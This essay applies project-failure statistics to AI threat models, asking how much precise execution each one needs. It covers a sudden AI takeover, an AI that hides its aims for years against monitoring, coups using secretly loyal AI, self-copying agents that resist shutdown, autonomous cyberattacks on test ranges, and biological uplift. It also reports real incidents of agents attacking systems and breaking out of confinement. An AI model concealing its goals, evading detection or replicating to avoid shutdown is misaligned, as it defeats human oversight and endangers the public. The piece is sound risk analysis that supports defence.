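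Each added target rules out most of the remaining projects. In the 2026 figures, about one in six of the projects that kept to their budgets also finished on time, and about one in sixteen of those also delivered the promised benefits. Five in a thousand of all the projects did all three. Flyvbjerg's earlier estimate, in Cato Institute's *Megaprojects*, was about one in a thousand. He estimated that one very large project in ten is on budget, one in ten is on schedule and one in ten delivers its benefits, and he multiplied the three rates. This treats the outcomes as independent, which they probably aren't, since delays tend to raise costs. The two figures also cover different mixes of projects.

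### Which projects count, and against which budget

In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) include every project for which they can get valid and reliable data, rather than the ideal random sample of all projects. They acknowledge that their sample is probably not representative. They believe projects in general perform worse than the sample shows, because well-managed projects tend to keep better records and managers of bad ones have reasons to hide theirs.

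The argument from Flyvbjerg's team is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because the team has not published its full database, some of which is covered by confidentiality agreements. Flyvbjerg explained in CleanTechnica's *Bent Flyvbjerg, Author of How Big Things Get Done, Talks Pumped Hydro* (2024) that new projects are often added because somebody contacts the team. The projects people volunteer may be unusual. The database also leaves out unfinished projects, according to Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*. It therefore can't show how many large projects are abandoned.

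Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the budget at the time of the decision to build. The engineering scholars Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui objected to this in 2018, preferring the later budget in the construction contract. Suppose a government approves a bridge at £100 million, signs a contract for £130 million and finally pays £143 million. The overrun is 43% measured from the approved budget and 10% measured from the contract. The contract is the right starting point for judging the builder, but the earlier budget is better for judging how well people foresee the results of a long plan, because it is the forecast they relied on when they committed themselves.

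Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui compared Flyvbjerg's findings on overruns to fake news, and Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, called the data and conclusions behind his explanation the product of methodological artifacts. Flyvbjerg's team replied that one of Love's own studies had found overruns in 95% of 58 Australian transport projects, even when measured from the contract. In the team's own data, 86% of transport projects overran. The critics have not shown that overruns are rare, but they are right that the size of an overrun depends heavily on the point from which it is measured.

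Overruns were milder in a complete set of projects with public data. In *Project delivery performance*, Chapman (2024) examined all 138 major road schemes that England's national roads agency completed between 2001 and 2016. Of the 134 with cost data, 42% came in at or below the budget set at the final decision to build, and 60% came in no more than 10% above it. The median overrun was 2.4%. The share within budget rose from 33% in the first eight years to 61% in the next eight, so the agency seems to have learned, although Chapman could not establish which changes in its methods helped. Roads are among the easier large projects, and one well-supervised agency in one country can't represent all others.

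Benefits are harder to measure than costs. Välilä (2024) points out in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* that Flyvbjerg's studies measure benefits by the number of users in the first year. A railway whose traffic builds up slowly will therefore look disappointing even if it meets its forecast ten years later. Flyvbjerg replies that projects with fewer users than forecast in the first year tend to fall short later as well.

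### What an extra year costs

To find out whether long projects do worse than short ones, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2004), in *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?*, compared overruns with the time from the decision to build until the project opened. They knew this time for 111 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels. They set aside the ten that had taken 13 years or more, because those did not fit a straight line, and for the other 101 they found

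Cost overrun (%) = 0.4 + 4.64 × years

The line gives a cost overrun of about 14% for a three-year project and 47% for a ten-year one. Each extra year adds about $46 million to the cost of a billion-dollar project, not counting interest on loans. For a project as large as the Channel Tunnel, each extra day adds about $1 million.

The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points a year. Project length explains only about 12% of the variation in overruns. When the researchers allowed for differences between Europe, North America and the rest of the world, the estimate fell to 3.28 points a year. *Different Cost Performance* (2013) found 3.74 points a year among 78 Dutch transport projects.

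The study measures duration by the years a project actually took, rather than the years its planners expected. A ten-year project in the data may be a five-year plan that went badly. If engineers hit unexpected rock, a tunnel takes longer and costs more, so duration and cost would rise together even if a longer duration didn't itself raise costs. The study therefore doesn't show that a plan designed to last ten years will overrun by more than one designed to last three. A better test would compare overruns with planned duration, the only duration a planner knows at the start.

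Under the product rule, any step can end the whole plan, so the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. In these projects, however, each extra year was associated with a roughly constant increase in cost. Most setbacks used up money without stopping the work, so a builder with enough reserves can absorb many of them.

Larger bridges and tunnels had larger percentage overruns, but larger roads and railways did not. A project's size was not significantly linked to how long it took.

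### Software and extreme overruns

The average overrun is a poor guide when a few projects go far over budget. According to *How Big Things Get Done*, 18% of information-technology projects exceed their budgets by more than 50% after inflation, and the average overrun in that group is 447%. Even if every other project came in on budget, the average overrun across all IT projects would be about 80%. A reserve of 50% would cover any overrun in 82% of projects, but it would fall far short of the average overrun in the rest.

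Much of the loss in large projects comes from a few bad cases that somebody could have stopped early, as with the AI agents that occasionally had a "meltdown" during long runs.

Software had a reputation for failure long before Flyvbjerg's book. In 1994 the Standish Group, an American research firm, classed only 16% of software projects as successful. It called 53% "challenged", meaning finished but late, over budget or missing features, and said companies had cancelled the other 31%. People have quoted these figures ever since. The software researchers Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold later pointed out that Standish's average cost overrun of 189% was several times higher than other surveys had found. They also noted that Standish seemed to have asked executives for stories of failure, which would have skewed its sample toward failed projects.

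Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef raised a different objection in 2010. Standish counts a project as successful if it stays within its estimates, however inflated those are. Suppose one manager gives honest estimates that are too low half the time, while another triples every estimate and never exceeds it. The second manager gets a perfect score, although the first one's forecasts are far more useful. The same problem affects any count of projects that met their budgets, including Flyvbjerg's, because a high success rate may only reflect generous budgets.

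The word "failure" can mean that a project produced no working software, or that it produced working software but missed its targets. Standish's categories separate the two. If its figures were right, about 69% of the projects ended with working software, more than four times as many as it called successful.

Flyvbjerg's main remedy for bad estimates is reference class forecasting. A planner looks at how far similar past projects exceeded their budgets and adjusts the new estimate to match, rather than just adding up the cost of each step. Past overruns include the cost of surprises that no planner would have listed. The National Infrastructure Commission's *Technical annex OGP nuclear power reference classes* covers 128 projects to build pressurised-water reactors, a common type of nuclear reactor. Costs overran on 97% of them, with a median overrun of 47% and a mean of 95%. Someone planning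 another such reactor would need to add 47% to the usual estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and a good deal more for a high chance.

### Seventy approvals

Large public programmes can also fail because too many people have to agree. *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1973) studied a federal programme meant to create jobs in Oakland, California, through public works, and counted 70 separate agreements that it needed from federal agencies, city officials and others. If each agreement had a 99% chance, and they were independent, the chance of getting all 70 would be 49%. At 95% each, the chance would fall below one half after 14 agreements and to 3% after all 70.

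By this calculation, a programme can stall even when nobody opposes it and each participant is right to think their own approval very likely.

In 1982 the political scientist Elinor Bowen replied by taking the use of probability theory further. Pressman and Wildavsky had only multiplied the chances together. Bowen also considered repeated requests and approvals that affect one another, which made success look much more likely. Her analysis supports four tactics, which the following invented figures illustrate:

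| What the programme's supporters do | Chance of getting every approval |
|---|---|
| Ask once for each of 70 approvals, at 95% each | 3% |
| Ask a second time after any refusal | 84% |
| Bundle the approvals into ten packages, at 90% each | 35% |
| Win ten approvals at 95%, after which the other 60 have a 99.5% chance each | 44% |
| Cut the programme so that it needs only 20 approvals, at 95% each | 36% |

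The first tactic is persistence. An official who says no in March may say yes in June, once the budget has changed or someone has answered an objection. The 84% figure holds only if the second request is as likely to succeed as the first. If officials who refuse once always refuse again, a second request does not improve the odds.

Bundling works because each separate decision is another chance to say no. A package of seven requests may be harder to approve than any one of them, so its chance in the table is 90% instead of 95%. That is still much better than the roughly 70% chance that seven separate requests would all be approved. Officials may also accept a part they dislike for the sake of the rest.

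Each approval can also make the next more likely. Once the mayor, the port and two agencies have agreed, the next official has less reason to refuse and may look foolish for blocking the programme. Officers deciding whether to join a coup face a similar calculation. The chance of each approval then depends on the order of the requests, so supporters can improve their odds by starting with the people whose agreement will sway others.

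Supporters can drop the parts that need the most agreement. This raises the chance that some of the programme is carried out, but the smaller programme may create fewer jobs than originally promised.

Bowen's reply makes it much less puzzling that some programmes succeed. Alexander went further in 1989 and suggested that success may require organisations to depend on one another. Presumably, an agency that will need the city's help next year has a reason to cooperate now. On this view, a plan with many such links may look fragile, but the links can also help it succeed. Neither argument includes real probabilities, so they show what could happen but not how often it does.

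Three of the four tactics involve asking people openly. A group with a secret plan can use them only among people it trusts, because someone who refuses may report the request before the group can ask again.

### Why solar farms overrun less than nuclear plants

Both a solar farm and a nuclear plant can cost billions and need many approvals, but their records are very different. Inside Climate News gives these average cost overruns from Flyvbjerg's database:

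| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 16% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Electricity transmission | 8% |
| Solar power | 1% |

Flyvbjerg attributes most of this pattern to modularity, which means building something large out of many copies of something small. Factories make solar panels by the million, and crews install them the same way thousands of times. He argues that people are bad at getting things right the first time and learn by trial and error. If a crew building 1,000 units takes twice as long as planned on each of the first ten but finishes the rest on schedule, the whole job takes only 1% longer than planned. Builders of nuclear plants get much less practice because each plant is largely its own design, and safety requires them to get nearly everything right from the start.

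A solar farm also depends less on any one part. If 1% of its panels fail, it loses about 1% of its power, whereas a plan with 100 steps that must all succeed fails nearly two times in three if each step has a 1% chance of failing. Solar farms can contain far more parts than many failed projects did, so the number of parts matters less than whether each one has to work.

Dividing a project into pieces isn't enough to prevent overruns. In 2004, Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested the idea that roads and railways have smaller overruns than bridges because they can open in stages, while a bridge is useless until complete. Their data did not support it. Flyvbjerg thinks airports would suit modular construction, since builders could make corridors and gates elsewhere and join them on site, but his book lists airports among the project types with extreme overruns. Repeating the same work often enough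 to learn from it does seem to help.

Modularity can't account for the whole difference between solar and nuclear projects, because nuclear plants also take longer to build, face stricter rules and meet more public opposition. Size is probably not the explanation. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* describes a separate study by Benjamin Sovacool and his co-authors, which found that larger dams had worse overruns but that nuclear plants were prone to overruns at any size. Small modular reactors would provide a better test, because they would combine nuclear technology with factory production. Flyvbjerg doubts that the first ones will avoid the usual delays.

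Builders can rehearse a project even if they will build it only once. Flyvbjerg recommends working through detailed simulations first, as Pixar does before it makes a film, because mistakes on a computer are cheap to correct. He prefers long planning followed by fast building, because a shorter build leaves less time for something unexpected to happen. Budzier says projects that deliver on cost, time and benefits spend 20–30% of their total cost on planning, compared with 3–5% for most projects. But only about one project in 200 does this well, and an organisation that can afford so much planning may have other advantages, such as experienced staff or a patient owner.

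### Late, expensive and finished

The Sydney Opera House opened years late, cost far more than its budget and ended its architect's career there, but it is one of the most famous buildings in the world. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope went 450% over budget, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, and now sends back the images astronomers wanted. Both projects count as failures if success means keeping the promises made for them.

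A project can also deliver what was planned and still fail. Budzier describes a German supermarket company that spent half a billion euros on an accounting system. It went live on time and won awards, but 15 months later a new chief executive scrapped it because it did not suit the business. The Channel Tunnel has carried trains for decades, yet an economic evaluation concluded that Britain would have been better off without it.

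The share of Chapman's roads that succeeded depends heavily on the test used. Only 42% met their budgets, and about two-thirds had a lower ratio of benefits to costs than planners had forecast. But 93% were worth at least as much as they cost. These values include estimates of benefits over the decades after the roads opened, which could prove too optimistic. Välilä used simulation to reach a similar conclusion about Flyvbjerg's data. Under a range of assumptions about how valuable the projects were, an average project with the usual cost overrun and shortage of users still produced a net benefit in about seven out of eight simulations.

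The goal can also change during a project. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* notes that a project with a large overrun is almost never quite the one originally costed, because its planners have revised the design. Some of the extra money corrects mistakes, and some pays for a better building. The final cost doesn't show whether the planners were recovering from a bad plan or giving up on the original aim.

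All the projects in Flyvbjerg's database were finished, though most were late, over budget or less beneficial than promised. Their builders could usually get more money and time, so an error in the plan seldom ended the project. The 0.5% figure is therefore the share of completed projects that met their budget, schedule and promised benefits. The share of large projects that achieve their main purpose must be much higher, but nobody can calculate it from this database, which leaves out abandoned projects.

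## Which threat models depend on precise execution

Some plans need precise execution, meaning that nearly every step must succeed, in order, with little room for recovery or retries. A plot, for example, may end with its first visible mistake. Other plans can succeed despite errors, as when a railway opens late and over budget. Similarly, noise-tolerant threats still cause harm when many steps or attempts fail. An agent with a given error rate could therefore be harmless in one threat model and dangerous in another. Accidents and gradual disempowerment are the most noise-tolerant threats because they need no successful plan. Most other threats lie between these extremes, and two versions of the same scenario can differ greatly in how much precision they need.

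### Five tests

Five questions help to show how much precision a threat model requires:

1. How many steps must all succeed? A step counts only if the actor has no other way past it.
2. Can the actor notice errors and repair them in time? The raiders at Abbottabad could carry on without their crashed helicopter, but the rescuers at Desert One could not replace theirs.
3. Does a failure alert defenders? A failed coup does, while Aum Shinrikyo's failures mostly went unnoticed.
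4. How many independent attempts are possible, counting everyone who might try?
5. Does partial success still do harm? An intruder halfway through a company's network may already have stolen files, but plotters who arrest half a cabinet have usually failed.

The number of steps is often the easiest of these to count, but on its own it is a poor measure of how fragile a plan is. A thousand-step plan can be more robust than a three-step plan if the actor can redo any step of the first but gets only one try at each step of the second.

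### Skill and detection

Suppose an attack has twelve stages, each of which succeeds 90% of the time. By the product rule, the whole attack succeeds with chance p = 0.9^12, or 28%. If the defenders catch and stop the attacker after a failed attempt with chance q, the formula for Aum Shinrikyo's repeated attempts gives the chance of eventual success as

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The table shows what this implies for attackers of different skill.

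| Success at each stage | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 3% | 22% |
| 90% | 28% | 44% | 89% |
| 95% | 54% | 70% | 96% |

For an attacker with a 90% success rate per stage and a q of 0.5, halving the error rate raises the chance of eventual success from 44% to 70%. Lowering q to 0.05 instead raises it to 89%. An attacker who fails at 30% of stages but rarely gets caught does almost as well as one who fails at 10% and gets a single try. Detection and response can therefore matter more than the attacker's reliability, although most tests of AI agents measure only reliability.

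The formula assumes that the attacker never runs out of time or money. At a q of 0.05, the attacker with a 90% chance of success at each stage makes about three attempts on average before the campaign ends, whether it succeeds or fails, while the attacker with a 70% chance makes about sixteen. Sixteen attempts take less than a day if each lasts an hour, but sixteen years if each lasts a year.

The calculation also assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier results, but copies of one model may fail in the same way. Suppose the model always gets one stage wrong against 40% of targets and succeeds in 47% of attempts against the rest. It still succeeds in 28% of attempts on average, but with q = 0.05, its average chance of eventual success against a target is 57% instead of 89%. Against the 40% of targets where it always fails, extra copies only give defenders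 more chances to notice the attack.

### A single decisive takeover

In the threat model that needs the most precision, an AI system that has so far seemed obedient disables all its opponents before they can respond. A failed attempt would alert everyone able to shut the system down, so q is close to 1 and retries hardly help. For a 90% chance of success, a twelve-stage plan would need a 99.1% success rate at each stage, and a hundred-stage plan would need 99.9%. The system could rehearse some stages on computers, but not the reactions of governments and armies.

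According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, losing control of AI would probably require systems that can carry out complex plans on their own over long periods. The report judged in February that agents couldn't yet do this, because they consistently failed on longer tasks and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. That gap has narrowed, and the best public models now complete 27-hour software tasks half the time. This is still far from a 99.9% success rate at each stage of a plan that other people are trying to stop.

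Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about superhuman AI, which would presumably make far fewer mistakes than today's agents. It could also wait for a plan with few stages and good odds. Each system may get only one attempt, but the world will contain many systems. If twenty of them each made an independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. The attempts might not be independent, because the first failure could lead governments to restrict later systems. It is hard to predict how strongly governments would react, particularly if the failure looked like an ordinary accident.

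### A long concealed bid for power

The AI in the *AI 2027* scenario spends years gaining influence before it attacks anyone. This plan takes many more steps than a sudden takeover would, but most of them are ordinary useful work. A mistake in that work looks like any other software error, and the AI can fix it or try again. The plan depends throughout on nobody discovering the AI's aim and acting to stop it.

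If an AI has a 1% chance of being detected each month, it has a 70% chance of staying hidden for three years. At 3% a month, that chance falls to 33%. Modest improvements in monitoring could therefore make a plan that depends on staying hidden for years much less likely to succeed, provided that people respond to what they find.

Barak and Edelman's version needs more precision than one in which the AI works inside a single company, because its companies, political campaigns and secret laboratories would expose the AI to many more people and give it much slower feedback.

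Christiano's influence-seeking systems depend less on precise execution because they have no joint plan. If investigators discovered one of them, the others could continue. The length of the scenario therefore matters less than how many systems have similar aims and how much discovering one would help people find the others.

### AI-enabled coups

People could also use AI to seize power for themselves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group, or even one person, could seize control of a state, including an established democracy, with AI far more capable than today's. Such AI would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. The three main dangers they identify are that military and government AI might obey a single leader, that AI systems might have secret loyalties, and that a few people might have exclusive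 access to the most powerful systems.

All three reduce the number of people who have to cooperate. About half of recorded coup attempts have succeeded, but only plotters with enough human support made an attempt. A leader whose robots obey only him doesn't need to persuade any commanders.

A small force can be enough for a coup if nobody else intervenes, so the robots would not need to replace the whole army. Davidson and colleagues cite coups by 60 troops in Dahomey in 1967 and ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. They add that a coup would be much less risky for someone who could reliably tell in advance which AI systems would support it.

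Davidson and colleagues' scenarios differ greatly in how much precision they require. In one, the head of an AI company has his systems make each new generation secretly loyal to him, until the armed forces are using them. This plan has many steps, and one discovery could expose all of it. If auditors had a 10% chance of finding the secret in each generation, it would survive five generations 59% of the time. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, researchers could already train AI to deceive its users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover.

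In another scenario, someone hacks many military systems at once. If one company's AI has designed most of the systems in a hurry, they may share the same few weaknesses, so the attacker would need far fewer successes than the hundreds of separate break-ins that the plan seems to require. Shared weaknesses would also help the defenders, since one repair could protect every system if they found the flaw in time.

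A private army would have to stay hidden until it was ready, which is practically impossible today because building one takes many people and a long time. Davidson and colleagues expect automated research and factories to make an army quicker to build and easier to conceal. The factories would still need materials, power and space, which outsiders could notice.

A more conventional coup might depend on a single deception. In one of the scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a few conspirators hack it to tell everyone that the army already supports the coup. Singh's research on coups suggests why this could work: officers join when they expect others to join. But the plan could also fail all at once if a trusted general announced that the adviser's claim was false.

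In the version that tolerates the most errors, an elected leader gradually removes the limits on his own power. Davidson and colleagues describe a president who uses AI to win elections, watch the population and prosecute opponents selectively. If a court overturns one decree, he can try another, and he keeps whatever he gained before. Most of his failures would be public but would not remove him from office. Elections and courts can still stop him if they do so before he controls them.

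Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from several independent providers and that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Both measures restore some of the steps in a coup that automation removed. Suppose a coup needs robots from three providers, each with a 30% chance of obeying an illegal order. If the three are independent, the chance that all obey is about 3%. If the same flaw would make all three obey, the chance stays near 30%.

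With measures like these, Davidson and colleagues think the risk could become very low, although they concede that a powerful leader could remove many of them. Their argument depends on AI that doesn't yet exist and, in several scenarios, on armed forces adopting it despite the danger. The plotters would also be taking a risk, because an AI with hidden goals might help them seize power and later take it from them.

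### Agents that sustain themselves

An AI agent could become hard to stop without having to defeat anyone. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes systems that would earn enough to pay for their own computing and keep running without human help. They would copy themselves to new machines and treat each one as disposable, so no single company or government could easily shut them down.

Such a population would behave rather like an epidemic. Suppose each copy has a 60% chance of setting up two more before someone shuts it down, and otherwise sets up none. Each copy then leaves 1.2 successors on average. A population that starts with one copy still dies out two times in three, but one that starts with ten copies on unconnected machines dies out less than 2% of the time. If the chance of setting up two more falls to 40%, the average drops to 0.8, and the population eventually dies out however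 large it was at the start.

Self-sustaining agents may therefore need to execute their first steps fairly precisely but tolerate many failures once they have spread. Defenders can win by shutting copies down faster than the remaining ones can replace them, even if they don't find every copy.

The copies may also all depend on one company's model, in which case that company can cut them off together. Copies running on downloaded models would avoid this, but the best downloadable models are some months behind the leading ones.

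In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing cloud-computing companies' identity checks. Researchers had demonstrated persistence only in certain laboratory settings. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of behaviour that people often confuse. By October, agents had done two of them, breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of their own confinement, but escaping fully and infiltrating an organisation as an insider were still hypothetical. In the best-known incident, roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face over six days in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

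An agent that merely pays its bills and survives might commit fraud or sell ordinary services for years without threatening many lives. To do much greater harm, it would probably have to carry out one of the other threats, and surviving would mainly give it more time and more attempts.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks has changed faster than that on any other threat here. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* still said that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks without people. According to a summary by the news site TechInformed, agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

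The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for them to attack. One of these, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first complete success, in April. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

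If every step were equally risky, completing all 32 steps in 30% of runs would require a 96% success rate at each step, and runs would complete about 18 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged somewhat more than that, so its failures may have been concentrated in the later steps, although ten attempts are too few to be sure.

The same model could not complete a range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only seven steps. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network that it had to cross first. Someone counting steps would have wrongly predicted that Cooling Tower was the easier of the two attacks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed both in later tests.

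Spending more on computing power can produce some of this progress without a better model. The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models from August 2024 to February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used during an attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of a plateau.

In December the AI Security Institute reported results on a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

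A model with a 78% chance of success would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably higher. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol also suggests that copies of a model tend to succeed or fail together on a given network. Retries would have helped the older model little and were unnecessary for the newer ones. Defenders could therefore see years of failed attempts by AI and then, after one new release, a long run of successes.

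These results don't measure the chance of a successful attack on a real company. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. No security team was watching the network, so clumsy actions had no consequences (q = 0 in the detection formula). Even an intruder that makes no technical mistakes could have trouble if defenders respond. If each of 32 steps has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that somebody acts on, the intruder has only a 19% chance of completing them all without setting off such an alarm.

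There is a little evidence from defended networks. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the consulting firm Booz Allen gave 18 American and Chinese models an attack to carry out alone, part of it against a defended network, and only Claude Mythos completed it. The firm gave the models no supporting software, so the test may understate what they could do with it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that future tests need defenders who can detect an attack and fight back. It also describes a model that saved time and money by building on progress another model had already made. A failed attack can therefore make the next one easier if nobody fully cleans up after it.

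Attackers already use AI against many targets at once. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that misused the company's own model. Anthropic attributed the operation with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The AI did 80–90% of the work against about 30 organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The attackers breached only a small number of them, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

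A spy may need only a few of many attempted break-ins to succeed. If 30 attempts each had an independent 10% chance, at least one would succeed 96% of the time. But people still did part of the work in the spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted, so it is evidence about supervised agents. Anthropic could disrupt it because the attackers depended on its service.

Attempts are also becoming cheap. According to the news site The Decoder, a long attempt at one of the institute's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Cheap attempts help most against the many networks that have some weakness the model can handle, though they help little against a single network that it consistently fails to enter.

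After the December results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Thieves and spies who attack many targets already tolerate a high rate of failure. But attackers trying to shut down a whole country's power or water might have to enter many well-defended systems and stay hidden in all of them until they were ready, because the first visible attack would alert the defenders of the others.

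### Biological misuse

Many of the fears about AI and biological weapons concern people who lack laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI would make up for that lack. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with some of the models' safety filters turned off. The participants worked alone on five tasks, three of which represented the core of making a virus.

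Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the true completion rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

AI did seem to help people get further. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages. In one of the core tasks, growing cells, 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 without it. But 49 of those 53 did not complete the other two core tasks, so help with one step made little difference to the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues estimated from all the tasks combined that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

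Within eight weeks, 94% of the participants had not succeeded, even though they could try each task as often as they liked and nobody punished them for failing. The detection formula predicts that everyone eventually succeeds when q is zero and time is unlimited. Some participants had left or missed too many sessions, and the rest may have run out of time or repeated errors they didn't understand. Being free to retry helps much less when each attempt is slow and gives little indication of what went wrong.

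The results on computer-based tasks were very different. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to one of the trial's researchers in a post for METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even some experts, on computer-based tasks. Novices in the trial may have lacked practical skill, or they may not have known how to get good answers from the models.

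Today's models are much more capable than those of mid-2025, so the trial can't show how much help a novice would get now. It also can't show how much AI would help trained biologists, who already have the practical skills the participants lacked. But an attack would also require stages beyond laboratory work, and the trial didn't test those.

Persistent efforts can still fail, as Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme did. If an attack succeeded, the harm would depend heavily on whether the agent spreads between people. An agent that doesn't spread harms only the people it reaches directly, but a contagious one could go on causing harm without further action by the attacker. A plan that needs precise execution in the laboratory might therefore need very little of it afterwards. How many people could complete the laboratory work with AI's help is one of the most contested questions in the field.

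### The threats compared

An asterisk marks a contested entry, where accounts of the threat disagree or the evidence is too thin to settle the answer.

| Threat | Steps that must all succeed | Can the actor repair errors? | Does failure alert defenders? | Independent attempts | Does partial success do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decisive takeover | Many, unless the AI finds a short plan* | Rarely | Yes | One per AI system* | Possibly* |
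| Long concealed bid for power | Few, but secrecy must last* | Usually | Only if people recognise the aim | Few, or many if there is no joint plan* | Yes* |
| Coup using military AI | Few, if the systems obey one person* | Rarely, once it has begun | Yes | Usually one | Sometimes |
| Gradual power grab by an elected leader | Few | Usually | Yes, but the leader may stay in office | Many | Yes |
| Self-sustaining rogue agents | Several at first, few after they spread* | Usually | Sometimes | Many, unless they depend on one provider | Limited* |
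| Cyberattacks on many targets | Dozens per target, but any target will do | Usually | Often not* | Many | Yes |
| Cyberattack on one well-defended target | Dozens | Sometimes* | Usually* | Few | Sometimes |
| Biological misuse | Several* | Sometimes, but slowly | Often not* | Several, but slow | Depends on whether the agent spreads* |
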